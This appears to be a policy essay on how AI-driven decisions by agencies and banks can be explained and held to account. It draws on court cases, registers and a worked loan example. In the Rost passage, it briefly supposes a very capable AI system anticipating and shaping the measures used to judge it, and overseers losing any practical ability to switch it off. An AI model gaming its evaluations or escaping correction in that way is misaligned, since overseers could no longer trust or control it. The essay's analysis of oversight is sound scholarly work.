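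A duty to give reasons for AI decisions could easily have the same problem. The main audience for an explanation is whoever can punish a bad one, so a duty that only courts enforce will produce documents written for lawyers. A designer can limit the damage by setting an expiry date on each requirement and by not asking for the same explanation twice. Caputo proposes a reusable dossier on each AI system, so that an agency doesn't have to document the system again for every decision.

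### Accountability through dismissal

An elected leader who can dismiss an agency's heads has another way to control it. Congress had allowed the president to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump fired one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, in March 2025 without alleging any of these. He told her that keeping her would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Six of the nine Supreme Court justices upheld the dismissal in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent behind such protections. That precedent had also shielded the leaders of roughly two dozen other agencies, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court expands Trump's power over the federal bureaucracy*.

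Chief Justice Roberts argued that when one president is in charge and things go badly, people "know whom to blame—and whom to fire". Caputo distinguishes between understanding why an agency made a decision and knowing who is responsible for it. *Slaughter* makes responsibility clearer, but it does not help anyone understand a decision. A voter who dislikes one merger ruling also has to weigh it against everything else the president has done.

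The case concerned dismissal, so agencies still have to give reasons and courts can still review them. But the reasons may become less honest, because a commissioner who can lose her job for displeasing the president has a motive to work out what he wants and then look for respectable grounds for it.

The majority left some questions open, including whether Congress may protect the judges of specialist courts such as the Tax Court. It also said its opinion should not be read as casting doubt on the Federal Reserve's arrangements, to the extent that the Fed follows the tradition of the early national banks. Justice Thomas did not join that part. The Supreme Court dealt with the Fed directly the same day in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). Trump had tried to fire a Fed governor, Lisa Cook, over alleged false statements in mortgage documents. The Court refused, by five votes to four, to let the dismissal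 take effect during the litigation.

The Court's official summary of *Cook* describes a small reason-giving duty. Before a final decision, Cook was entitled to some explanation of the evidence against her, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. The summary also says that the law sets a substantial threshold for dismissal. Otherwise any misstep could become a pretext for removing a governor, and governors would have that in mind when deciding how to vote.

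In August, ABC News' *Trump moving forward with attempt to fire Lisa Cook* (2026) reported that the White House was trying again to fire her and had demanded a response. A duty to explain had given Cook time and a chance to answer. But a president can satisfy that duty by following the right steps, so her lasting protection is a court's power to rule that the reasons are not good enough.

*Slaughter* also affects proposals for an independent US body to review AI decisions. If that body makes binding rules or enforces them against companies, the president can probably dismiss its leaders at will. The majority accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, and it contrasted the power to sue with powers to investigate and inform. The independence of an auditor that examines the government's AI systems and reports to Congress would therefore be more likely to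 survive a legal challenge, but the auditor could not order an agency to change anything.

### Would this work if the agency were an AI system?

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that our theories of government assume "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. Central bankers and regulators fit this assumption because, however expert they are, they are human. Legislators know less than central bankers, but with help from staff economists they can tell whether inflation is on target, judge the Governor's explanation and appoint somebody else.

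Rost asks what would remain of this if the institution were an AI system far more capable than any human organisation. In Rost's favourable scenario, the system has narrow legal powers, people can lawfully suspend or replace it, its authority needs regular renewal, and it sincerely tries to carry out its mandate.

Rost argues that any one part of a central bank's accountability (information, justification or consequences) can be weak while the other two hold. A secretive bank may still have to face a legislative committee that can get the bank's head replaced. With a vastly more capable AI system, each part depends on whether the overseers can judge the system's performance for themselves. If they cannot, they learn little from disclosures, cannot evaluate justifications and do not know when to impose consequences. All three parts then fail together, and adding a fourth that depends on the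 same judgment would not help.

Rost also distinguishes between systems that people cannot understand because they lack information or research tools and systems whose reasoning is beyond human minds even with full access. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. Defendants could not see how it worked because its developer claimed trade secrecy, but it was a simple statistical model that people could have followed. Disclosure or better research tools can solve the first problem but not the second. Rost expects a superhuman system to pose the second, because its advantage comes from thinking in ways people cannot, and it would lose that advantage if it had to reason as they do.

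This is the most serious challenge to using central banks as a model, but it is less conclusive than it looks. Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the system independently, so evaluation fails there by definition. Rost's important claim is that several checks would fail at once, but a regulator cannot use the argument to judge how close any particular system is to that point. A central bank's checks are also less separate than Rost suggests, since legislators often question the Governor using the bank's own forecasts and minutes.

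People can also check many things they could not have worked out themselves. A doctor who could never find the decisive page among millions of medical files can still read it and say whether it supports a refusal. An AI system might therefore find a reason that people can assess, even if nobody understands how the system found it. It would then be hard to establish that this reason actually led to the decision. Rost also considers only a single system, but acknowledges that several systems with different objectives might check one another.

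### What a designer can borrow

Checkable forecasts are probably the most valuable practice to copy, because outsiders can score a forecast without understanding how it was made. Before refusing a disability claim, for example, an AI system could record the probability that the applicant will be in regular work two years later. Auditors could then compare thousands of these predictions with what happened. This measure can mislead, because an applicant with no other income may take a job that is ruining her health, and the system would count her as a success. Rost warns that a very capable system could also anticipate and shape the measures people use to judge it. People outside the agency should choose the measures and change them from time to time, and Rost suggests confining such systems to fields where outsiders can assess the results.

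A clear mandate carries over less well. The Bank of England's target works because it is a single number that somebody else measures. No number captures whether a benefit reaches the people who cannot sustain regular work, and a system told to halve wrongful payments could do so by refusing more claims. Mandates can also grow, and Rost describes how a legislature might give a successful system one new task after another, or approve afterwards what it did beyond its powers in a crisis. Gradual disempowerment would proceed through steps like these, each of which could be lawful and popular. Requiring a separate vote and published reasons for every extension would at least make legislators notice what they were giving away.

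Delegation to a central bank is also revocable. Parliament can change the Bank of England's mandate, and the Treasury has a reserve power to give it directions in extreme economic circumstances. A legislature can keep the same powers over an AI system, but as Rost points out, a formal power to override is not enough if people can't use it in practice. An agency that has dismissed its human examiners cannot switch off its software without stopping payments. To be able to switch it off, the agency would need to keep enough trained staff to take over and have them practise doing so.

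Some of what makes central banks accountable has no equivalent in software. The Fed's newcomers prepared harder because they had reputations to build, but a program has no career for a legislature to threaten. The legislature can threaten only the officials who chose the program and the company that supplied it. Central bankers need protection from dismissal so that fear does not affect their votes. With an AI system, that protection should go to the people who audit it, since the system itself does not need it.

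Another difference is the number of decisions. The Fed's committee holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so a diligent legislator can follow every decision, whereas a large benefits agency may decide thousands of claims in a day. Central banks also have an audience of academics, traders and former officials who know nearly as much as they do and see much of the same data. A benefits system has no such audience, since its files are private and its software may belong to a contractor. A designer would have to create one, for instance by giving accredited researchers secure access to the files and paying some of them to look for faults.

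## Deciding who is owed reasons: the person affected or the public

Anyone designing a duty to give reasons first has to choose whether the reasons are for the person affected or the public, because the two audiences need different information. A benefits agency usually writes to the person it has refused, while central banks explain themselves to a legislature and the public. An individual right to explanation entitles a person affected by a decision to learn how and why the institution made it. System-level legibility is the ability of the public and overseers to understand how a whole decision system works, what its aims are and how it is changing. European law already gives people some individual rights to explanation, and the EU's Court of Justice has ruled on what an adequate explanation contains. Some argue instead that institutions owe their explanations mainly to the public.

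### The case for an individual right

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a model that rated teachers and helped the city decide whom to dismiss. Teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain their scores. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues that such people lack "informed self-advocacy", the ability to influence the rules they live under, plan their lives around those rules and challenge mistakes. Teachers can't do any of this without knowing what the model rewards.

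The right applies to institutions that people cannot realistically avoid and in which some people have authority over others. Because it burdens those institutions, Vredenburgh has to show that nothing less burdensome would work. One alternative is to give people evidence without an explanation. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected each time. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. That was enough for his father, a retired lawyer, to file a discrimination complaint. Most applicants do not have a lawyer for a parent, and would not know what the test was supposed to measure or whether it was relevant to the job. To challenge the test, they would need the employer's reasons for using it.

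To limit the burden on institutions, Vredenburgh would have them explain their rules, why the rules are appropriate and what people can generally do to meet them, rather than give a detailed history of each decision. Experts would then help people, free of charge, apply these explanations to their own cases. Indiana's welfare caseworkers used to give this kind of help. After the state automated its system, people who received a notice of "failure to cooperate" had nobody to call to find out which form or signature was missing.

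Vredenburgh also accepts that unfairness is hard to see in a single case. American discrimination law therefore looks for patterns, such as an employer hiring one group at less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The free experts might notice patterns too, since they would see many cases, so even a right that belongs to individuals works best when somebody can compare their experiences.

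### Lazar's publicity requirement

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, starts from the power that AI gives to the people who control it. Nobody used to be able to influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions except through legislatures and courts. The head of the company behind COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending, could do so by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. Lazar's argument then runs as follows:

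1. Good results do not normally make power acceptable on their own. Powerful people must also follow known rules and answer for breaking them, which Lazar calls procedural legitimacy. And they need proper authority, which comes from the people over whom they have power.
2. Both depend on openness. People cannot enforce rules if they can't tell whether officials follow them, and authorising someone to act in secret is like consenting without knowing to what.
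3. The people who authorise power must therefore be able to determine that it is being used legitimately and by those they authorised. This is the publicity requirement.
4. They can determine this only if the powerful can explain how decisions are made and who makes them.
5. In a democracy the whole political community authorises power, so the powerful owe their explanations primarily to that community.

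Lazar illustrates the second step with a town that uses a computer to pick 1,000 litter constables at random. The town notifies only the people chosen and keeps no record. A stranger then orders a resident to pick up some litter. The resident cannot check whether the stranger is a constable, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables any authority.

On this view, an agency need not explain every decision, provided it can explain one when asked. An account of the whole system may be enough if a reasonably competent citizen could use it to judge whether the system is legitimate. This view also helps answer the objection that people will game a system once they know how it works. A tax authority could explain its fraud detection to elected representatives in private without telling tax evaders how to avoid being caught.

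Lazar argues that people who cannot tell whether they are being treated as equals are not being treated as equals. A critic could reply that a secretive but scrupulous official treats people as equals even if they can't tell. But even if the critic is right, people who cannot tell a scrupulous official from a corrupt one don't know when to replace him, so they need his reasons to be public to keep control over him.

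Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, objects that Lazar's test is mainly about whether a system follows existing rules. Britain cancelled its A-level exams during the pandemic, and the government used an algorithm to assign grades. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost most. Pamuk argues that the algorithm met Lazar's criteria, because the education secretary had authorised it and it did not discriminate on legally protected grounds. The public still rejected it, seeing it as another way the education system favoured private schools. People could trace the result to the government's stated aims of limiting grade inflation and preserving past averages. After protests, the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned. A system-level account should therefore include the system's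 aims and trade-offs, so that people can reject them even when they are lawful.

### How true letters can hide a changing system

Suppose a disability agency refuses applicants who can sit long enough to do regular desk work. At first, its AI system sets the cut-off at six hours a day. Every three months the agency retrains the system on past decisions, treating every refusal that nobody overturned as correct. Few people appeal, so most borderline refusals count as correct, and each new version lowers the cut-off by ten minutes. After three years, the system refuses people who can sit for only four hours a day.

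Every applicant still receives a true and clear reason. In the third year, the agency refuses one woman because she can sit for four and a half hours a day, which it considers enough for regular work, and it tells her so. She can dispute the medical evidence or argue that four and a half hours is too little. But she cannot learn from her letter that the agency would have approved the same file two years earlier. No official decided to tighten the benefit, so there was no decision to explain.

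If 40% of applicants can sit for six hours and 60% can sit for four, the refusal rate has risen from 40% to 60%. With 100,000 applicants a year, the agency now refuses 20,000 more of them, although the legislature has not changed the law.

A law centre that kept three years of letters could discover this by comparing them, much as Vredenburgh's free experts might. But enough applicants would have to give their private letters to the same people, whereas the agency could publish its cut-off every quarter at almost no cost.

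Individual explanations can entrench a bad system. Pamuk considers explanations of what people would have to change to get a different result. If a child-protection system told parents to move house or get mental health treatment, they would have little choice but to comply, even if the advice made no sense to them. By complying, they would also make the system's predictions more accurate, which would make the system harder to reform.

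An agency can also explain its system well to the public but not to the person affected. Suppose another agency publishes its cut-off, its error rates for every group, a log of all changes and a favourable independent audit. The system wrongly refuses only 3% of eligible applicants, including a man whose file contains another patient's scan. He can learn from the published documents that such mistakes happen, but not that he is one of the 3% or that the scan was the cause. He therefore could not correct his file, even though the public could steer the agency well.

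### Documenting a system and its changes

Caputo's reusable dossier, the Model and System Dossier, is the most detailed of these proposals for making a whole system legible. An agency would have to compile one for any AI system it relies on to make rules or decide cases, with more detail where more is at stake. The dossier would cover:

- what the system does, and whether staff who may overrule it ever do;
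- the data behind it, including known gaps;
- its error rates, including those for different groups, and the results of deliberate attempts to make it fail;
- what explanations it can produce for individual decisions, and their limitations;
- how the agency will detect drift, and how much drift will prompt a review;
- every change to the system and the reason for it;
- which officials are responsible, and what the supplier refuses to disclose.

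The dossier would be part of the administrative record, so people could challenge a decision in court by pointing to gaps in it. But an agency would not have to make individual decisions explainable. It could comply by recording that its system produces no reliable explanations, which would leave the man with the wrong scan no better off.

In the drift example, the log would list twelve rounds of retraining, but a reader might not realise how they had changed the system. Caputo therefore proposes requiring the agency to give notice of "material" changes and explain their expected impact. An update would count as material if it substantially changed the rate of refusals, the factors behind them, the effect on particular groups or the system's basic design. Caputo reasons that when an update alters the standard a system applies, it has in effect amended the agency's rule.

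The effect of this trigger depends heavily on which earlier version the agency uses for comparison. In the example, each update raises the refusal rate by less than two percentage points, so a three-point trigger will never go off if the agency compares each version only with the previous one. If it compares each version with the last one it publicly justified, the trigger goes off at the second update, after six months.

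Refusal rates can also rise because different people apply. To separate the two causes, the agency could keep 1,000 old files and run every new version on them. If the first version refuses 400 of them and the latest refuses 600, the system has changed. This test cannot show whether an unchanged system has become outdated. Caputo gives the example of a model trained on disability claims from before the pandemic, which may handle long COVID badly. To catch that, the agency would need doctors to examine some recent applicants independently.

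Judges can't do this technical work, so Caputo proposes "deference to audit". If an agency has compiled its dossier, tested and monitored its system and obtained independent verification, a court would presume that the technical side of its decision was reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests missed. Judges would be more sceptical of agencies without proper audits. The auditors would include the agency's own staff, outside bodies such as the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, and a central office for the most consequential systems. Caputo prefers deference to audit to having judges assess explanations of AI decisions, because an agency could win with a persuasive explanation that it composed after the decision.

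Deferring to audits would give agencies a strong motive to measure what their systems do, but auditors can still test for the wrong thing. If they test only whether a system for deciding disability claims reproduces the agency's recent decisions, it will pass every quarterly audit, because the agency trained it to do that. They also need to test whether its decisions serve the purpose of the benefit.

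Good documentation also does not guarantee that officials will defend their choices. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a tool that scores the risk of child maltreatment to help staff decide which families to investigate. The county published much of its data and methodology and commissioned outside evaluations, yet researchers still disagree about whether the tool is fair to Black and poor families. Pamuk objects that officials have not publicly justified the trade-offs to the people most affected. Caputo would require agencies to record in a dossier how they chose settings that reflect values, such as which errors to tolerate. Officials would have to write that part in plain language and defend it in person for the public to be able to use it.

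### What public registers reveal

Governments already publish simpler documents, such as algorithm registers, which list the automated systems a government uses, and impact assessments, which study whom a system might harm and how. The US government's register for 2025 lists 3,611 uses of AI. Agencies classed 445 of them as "high-impact", which broadly means that AI is the main basis for a decision with serious effects on people.

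Anyone can use the register to find out that a system exists and to look up its purpose, stage of development and often its supplier. For example, FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* describes entries for tools that look for grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes. Members of Congress who object to that use can now ask about those tools.

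But the disability agency could have kept an accurate entry in this register for three years without revealing that its cut-off had moved. The form in the White House budget office's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has fields for a system's purpose, outputs and training data, but none for the cut-off, the refusal rate or changes in the system's behaviour since the previous year. Some agencies also leave out the identification numbers that would let readers follow a system from one year to the next, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

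Information about safeguards is also incomplete. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use lacked some of the required risk management information. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tally of the government's data, counts 37 completed impact assessments and 16 established appeal processes among the 445 high-impact uses. The true numbers may be higher, because agencies left about 71% of these answers blank and are only required to give them for systems in full use.

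Government rules presume that certain kinds of AI use are high-impact, but an agency can determine that a particular use is not. Agencies did so for another 110 uses, often because AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Brookings found 32 uses that had lost their higher-risk label since 2024, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department. An agency could argue that AI was not the principal basis whenever an official signs off on an AI recommendation, however little the official checks. Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the previous administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

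The register leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and Brookings notes that it also omits AI projects run through DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme. The total is also not a good measure of how much work the government is handing to AI. Brookings calculates that reported uses rose by 69% in a year, while Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the rise at 105%, using a lower count for 2024. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, which the agency attributes mostly to changes in reporting.

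Other countries have made their registers more complete. Britain had published only 59 records by May 2025, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). By spring 2026 it had published 125 and had met a commitment to cover every relevant tool that government departments had identified by March 2025. That commitment did not extend to the public bodies attached to those departments, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) found that only 5% of 433 central government systems were in the public register, and warned that organisations had an incentive to class their systems as low risk. The Dutch Algorithm Register had 1,424 entries by spring 2026, though these include systems used by municipalities.

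Australia has required agencies to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, many were hard to find or uninformative, according to ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). A project described in ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker* saves successive versions of these statements so that readers can see what agencies have changed. A register could similarly record changes in how systems behave. If the disability agency published just its cut-off, refusal rate and results on the 1,000 old files each quarter, the drift would become obvious.

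### Which decisions need which duty

The two arguments apply differently to companies. Lazar distinguishes between a government acting in citizens' name, a platform enforcing copyright law on their behalf, and an ordinary company that has only society's permission to operate. The ordinary company must still show that it has this permission but may not have to meet the same procedural standards. Vredenburgh's right can cover a bank anyway, because many people need credit. The risk of gradual disempowerment gives regulators another reason to understand the bank's whole system, since lenders influence which businesses and neighbourhoods grow even when no borrower has a complaint.

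A reasonable division of duties would look like this:

| Decision | Reasons for the person affected | Account for the public or its representatives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing a benefit or removing a child | Always, with free help to use them | Always, including aims, error rates and changes |
| Setting a cut-off, or choosing or updating a model | None, since the choice affects everyone who applies | Before the change, and whenever later effects pass the trigger |
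| Selecting taxpayers for investigation | When the authority makes a decision against them | Aims and error rates in public, methods in private to a legislative committee |
| Refusing a bank loan | Always | Full access for the regulator, which publishes overall patterns |
| Sorting an agency's incoming mail | None | An entry in a register |

If money is short, a designer who wants to keep institutions steerable should fund the public account first. The choices that most affect an institution's direction, such as its aims and cut-offs, are not decisions about any one person, so an individual right to reasons may never cover them. Individual reasons are still worth giving for the recipients' sake, and auditors can compare a sample of letters with the dossier to check that the agency describes its system accurately. But someone who has only her own letter may think she was unlucky. If she also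 knows that the agency refused 20,000 more people this year because its cut-off moved, she has allies and a specific demand to make of her representative.

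## Setting the standard for an adequate reason

A bank that owes a refused borrower an explanation still has to decide what to put in it. It could send her its scoring formula, the factors that moved her score, the changes that would have got her approved, or an argument that the refusal was right. All four can be accurate, but they differ in whether they let her challenge the data about her, the inference the bank drew from it, the rule the bank applied, or the aim behind that rule.

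### Four explanations of one refused loan

Suppose a self-employed plumber asks a bank for a €12,000 loan to replace her van. The bank uses software to score every applicant and refuses anyone who scores below 60. She scores 54.

The bank could send her the formula:

score = 40 + 10*I* + 0.5*M* − 0.4*D* − 3*A*

Here *I* is her monthly income in thousands of euros (2.4), *M* is the number of months she has been self-employed (18), *D* is the percentage of her income that goes on existing debts (25), and *A* is the number of times she has applied for credit in the last six months (3). Her score is 40 + 24 + 9 − 10 − 9 = 54.

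She could find a wrong entry if she had the formula and her own data. An expert with the bank's records of past loans could test whether a month of self-employment should count for half a point. But neither could learn from the formula why the pass mark is 60. This formula is also unusually simple, whereas a neural network may have millions of weights, which nobody can read this way.

The second option is to rank the factors that moved her score:

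> Compared with our average self-employed applicant, you lost 21 points for your short time in self-employment, 6 for recent credit applications, 2 for your income and 2 for your existing debts.

Now she knows which entry to check first, but the ranking depends on whom the bank compares her with. If it compared her with other people who had been self-employed for 18 months, that factor would not count against her, and her credit applications might rank first. She also cannot tell why any of these factors should matter.

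A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the result:

> We would have approved your application if you had been self-employed for 30 months instead of 18, or if you had made one credit application in the last six months instead of three.

This is the most useful letter if she only wants the loan, because she can wait and apply again. But the bank chose which changes to mention, and could have told her to earn €3,000 a month instead. She may also stop comparing lenders, which could cost her money, without learning why the bank penalises people who compare them.

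Leben (2023), in *Explainable AI as Evidence of Fair Decisions*, argues that counterfactuals should also cover irrelevant traits. For example, a bank would have to show that a woman's result would have been the same if she had been a man. This would expose crude discrimination, but a model can also discriminate through stand-ins such as postcode or occupation, which stay the same when only the applicant's sex changes.

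Finally, the bank could justify the refusal by linking the facts to a rule and the rule to a purpose:

> We lend when we expect to earn more from the loans people repay than we lose on those they don't. We therefore refuse loans of this size to applicants whose risk of default is above about 9%. We estimate yours at 12%, mainly because you have been self-employed for only 18 months, and people with new businesses have defaulted more often.

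She can now reply that she has been self-employed longer than the bank thinks. She can argue that she did the same work as an employee for ten years, so other people's failed businesses are a poor guide to hers. She, or a politician who represents her, can also ask whether 9% is the right limit and whether profit alone should decide who can start a business in the town.

| What the bank sends | Data | Inference | Rule | Aim |
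| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formula or code | Yes, if she also has her own data | Only with an expert and records of past loans | She can see it, but not the grounds for it | No |
| Ranking of factors | Yes | Partly, since she knows what counted but not why | No | No |
| Counterfactual | Only for the factors it mentions | Hardly | She learns one way to pass | No |
| Justification | Yes, for the facts it cites | Yes | Yes | Yes |

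The justification doesn't make the other three redundant. An auditor would need the formula to check that the bank had described its decision truthfully.

### What the EU's Court of Justice requires

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) arose from a dispute over a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. The phone company refused the contract to a customer, CK, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her a poor risk. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrecy entitled it to say no more. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough. But the City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had complied, even though it had told her nothing new.

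CK went to court again. The Vienna court noticed that the agency's account of her credit seemed to be false, because it described her credit as very good when the actual assessment had found her unable to afford €10 a month. A court-appointed expert said that the agency should disclose her data, its formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this, it should also list the scores it had produced with the same method in the six months before and after hers.

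The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) required. The regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and the company must give one even if its system is complex.

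The judges reasoned that the information should help people use their GDPR right to contest these decisions, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for them. Sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation is therefore not enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that a counterfactual might be sufficient for a credit profile, but left the Vienna court to decide.

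The agency could not rely on trade secrecy to avoid the question either. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied people access whenever trade secrets were at stake. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR rules this out because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

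This procedure is worth copying in any duty to give reasons. The person affected gets an explanation she can read, and an official with the power to demand details can check that explanation against the formula. The word "actually" is also valuable because it makes a plausible but invented explanation unlawful.

But the judgment sets a low standard for content. The plumber's bank could probably satisfy it with the counterfactual letter. She would learn that she was refused the loan because she had applied to several lenders, but the bank would not have to justify counting this against her. Under the official guidelines that the judges cite, a company should give the rationale behind a decision "or the criteria relied on", so it can comply by listing its criteria. The judgment also covers only decisions that the GDPR treats as fully automated.

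### What reasons do in law

Lawyers expected reasons to do several jobs long before computers made decisions. Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, sort them into four groups:

- **Better decisions.** Someone who has to write down reasons works more slowly and carefully, and may find that a decision she favoured cannot be defended on paper.
- **Respect for autonomy.** Giving someone reasons treats her as a person who can assess them, which matters even if she has no right of appeal.
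- **Due process.** She can judge whether an appeal is worth the money and prepare her case, and the reviewing court has a record to examine.
- **Authority.** Reasons make an institution more accountable and its decisions more acceptable, and they help other people work out how to act in future.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues then ask whether explainable AI can do these jobs. Explainable AI is the field that builds tools for making AI systems understandable, including ones that produce rankings and counterfactuals. They conclude that it largely fails at the first three. A program does not worry about embarrassment or a reversal on appeal, so having to produce an explanation doesn't make it more careful. They doubt that a machine-generated explanation acknowledges anyone's autonomy, and think it gives people only limited help in contesting a decision. Yet such an explanation can be very good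 at strengthening an institution's authority, whether or not the institution deserves it. This is close to the danger that Sahoo calls "legitimacy laundering".

This is a strong argument against letting software satisfy the duty on its own, but a weaker one against the duty itself, because people still choose the system and its settings. If the bank's directors must publish their grounds for a pass mark of 60 before the software uses it, the directors risk embarrassment, and they may discover that they cannot defend the number. This is another reason to require an explanation of each rule before it takes effect, as well as a letter to each person refused.

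An institution that gives a reason also commits itself to applying that reason in similar cases, so the plumber can learn something about the bank's policy from a single letter. If the bank refused her because her risk was above 9%, it should refuse everyone else above 9%. The bank commits itself to much less if it only lists how many points she lost.

### Can technical explanations do these jobs?

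In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, an interdisciplinary group (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) examined when the law demands explanations from people. They were fairly optimistic, and recommended holding AI systems to a similar standard for the time being. Researchers have since tried to match particular tools to particular laws. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks explanation methods by how well their properties fit the EU's AI Act, but acknowledges that a legal explanation may need to cover more than causes.

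Part of the disagreement comes from treating all readers alike. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) identifies four audiences in European law: the data scientists who build a system, the person who operates it, the citizen it affects, and the regulator, judge or auditor who checks it. A ranking of factors that helps a data scientist find a bug may not be useful to a borrower.

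#### Giving the system's reasons

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, defend a more ambitious kind of technical explanation. They imagine a personnel manager, Herbert, who considers an applicant, April, one of the best three candidates, but his software leaves her out. The software may be biased against Black women, or it may have detected something he missed, and he can't tell which. Whether he follows the software or overrules it, his choice will be arbitrary, and it would be unfair to hold him fully responsible for it. The software would also be of little use if he could trust it only when its recommendation matched his own judgment.

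Baum and colleagues think Herbert needs to know the system's reasons. They distinguish normative reasons, which are facts that actually favour a decision, from motivating reasons, which are the considerations a decision-maker relied on, rightly or wrongly. The system should report its motivating reasons, because otherwise Herbert could not catch its mistakes. Suppose it had concluded that people with April's combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert could check whether that is true and dispute it if it isn't, or he could accept it and disagree that it should count against her.

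A counterfactual is less helpful for the second kind of disagreement. In another version of the story, April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university, and the system would have recommended her without the bribe. Herbert cannot tell from this counterfactual whether the system treats the bribe as evidence of bad character or merely ignores the Yale degree because of it, and he might accept one of these reasons but not the other.

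When Baum and colleagues attribute reasons to software, they mean only that some information plays the role of a reason in producing the output. They admit that a neural network may have no reasoning process to report, or one that people could never follow. They therefore propose approximating the network with a simpler model that behaves the same way in similar cases. They add that people's explanations of their own actions are approximations too.

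The proposal would help a loan officer decide whether to overrule the plumber's score. But even a perfect report of the system's reasons would only show the officer which factors the system counted against the plumber. Someone at the bank would still have to argue that those factors should count.

#### Justifying the decision

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, puts that argument at the centre of the duty to give reasons. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone reaches a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is how they defend it. People expect a judge to set out the facts and the law and connect them by an argument, not to describe which neurons fired or how her mind wandered during a hearing. Górski thinks explainable AI gives consumers the equivalent of a description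 of the neurons. He calls the result a "regulatory fiction", in which companies comply on paper while borrowers learn nothing they can use.

Górski would require a bank to set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and to connect them with a chain of argument. It could not just say that a credit agency had given the applicant a low score. He compares the bank to Polish courts, which usually follow expert witnesses but cannot justify a judgment only by saying that the expert had decided.

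His evidence that technical explanations confuse people comes partly from studies in which lawyers read texts where a tool had highlighted the passages that most influenced an AI system. The lawyers were unsure what to make of the highlighting. This is only indirect evidence about borrowers, who would see a short list of factors instead. The plumber could understand that she lost 21 points for her short time in self-employment, but she could not argue with it.

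Górski does not fully deal with the risk that a bank will refuse people for one reason and defend the refusals with another. He suggests that language models could draft justifications from the case file and the output of technical tools, but worries that they reason poorly and invent facts. Those weaknesses are less of an obstacle now that models have improved, but better models can also write more convincing false reasons.

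Górski and Baum et al. each supply something the other lacks. A duty to give reasons should require the institution to disclose the considerations the system relied on, as Baum et al. propose, and to argue that those considerations ought to count. If the institution cannot make that argument, it should change the system.

The bank also has to prepare for this early. *Enabling contestation*, a dissertation on AI in the courts, argues that a right to an explanation should shape how developers build a system as well as what people can ask for afterwards. If nobody recorded why the bank chose a pass mark of 60, its staff can only guess at the reason when the plumber complains.

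### From correcting an error to changing a policy

Suppose the plumber proves that she has been self-employed for 30 months. Her score rises to 60 and she gets her van. The bank has corrected an error but hasn't changed its policy, and it wouldn't have to even if a thousand other applicants corrected their files or followed the advice in their counterfactual letters.

To change the policy, people need to know what the bank is trying to achieve and what it gives up in the process. Suppose it earns €900 on a loan that a borrower repays and loses €9,000 on one that ends in default. If *p* is the probability of default, it breaks even when

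900(1 − *p*) = 9,000*p*

which gives a *p* of about 9%. That is where the bank's limit comes from. At the plumber's original estimated risk of 12%, 88 out of every 100 similar applicants would repay, but the bank refuses all 100 because lending to them would cost it €28,800 overall.

A legislature that knew this could respond, for example by having the government cover half of the bank's losses on small business loans. Each default would then cost the bank €4,500, and the bank would break even at a risk of about 17%, so it would have a reason to lend to all 100 applicants. The government would pay €54,000 for their 12 defaults, and legislators could debate whether that was a fair price for 88 loans that people repaid. They could also decide that the bank was right to refuse. They could not have that debate if they had only the formula, the ranking or the counterfactual, because none of these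 includes the bank's aim or what is lost by pursuing it.

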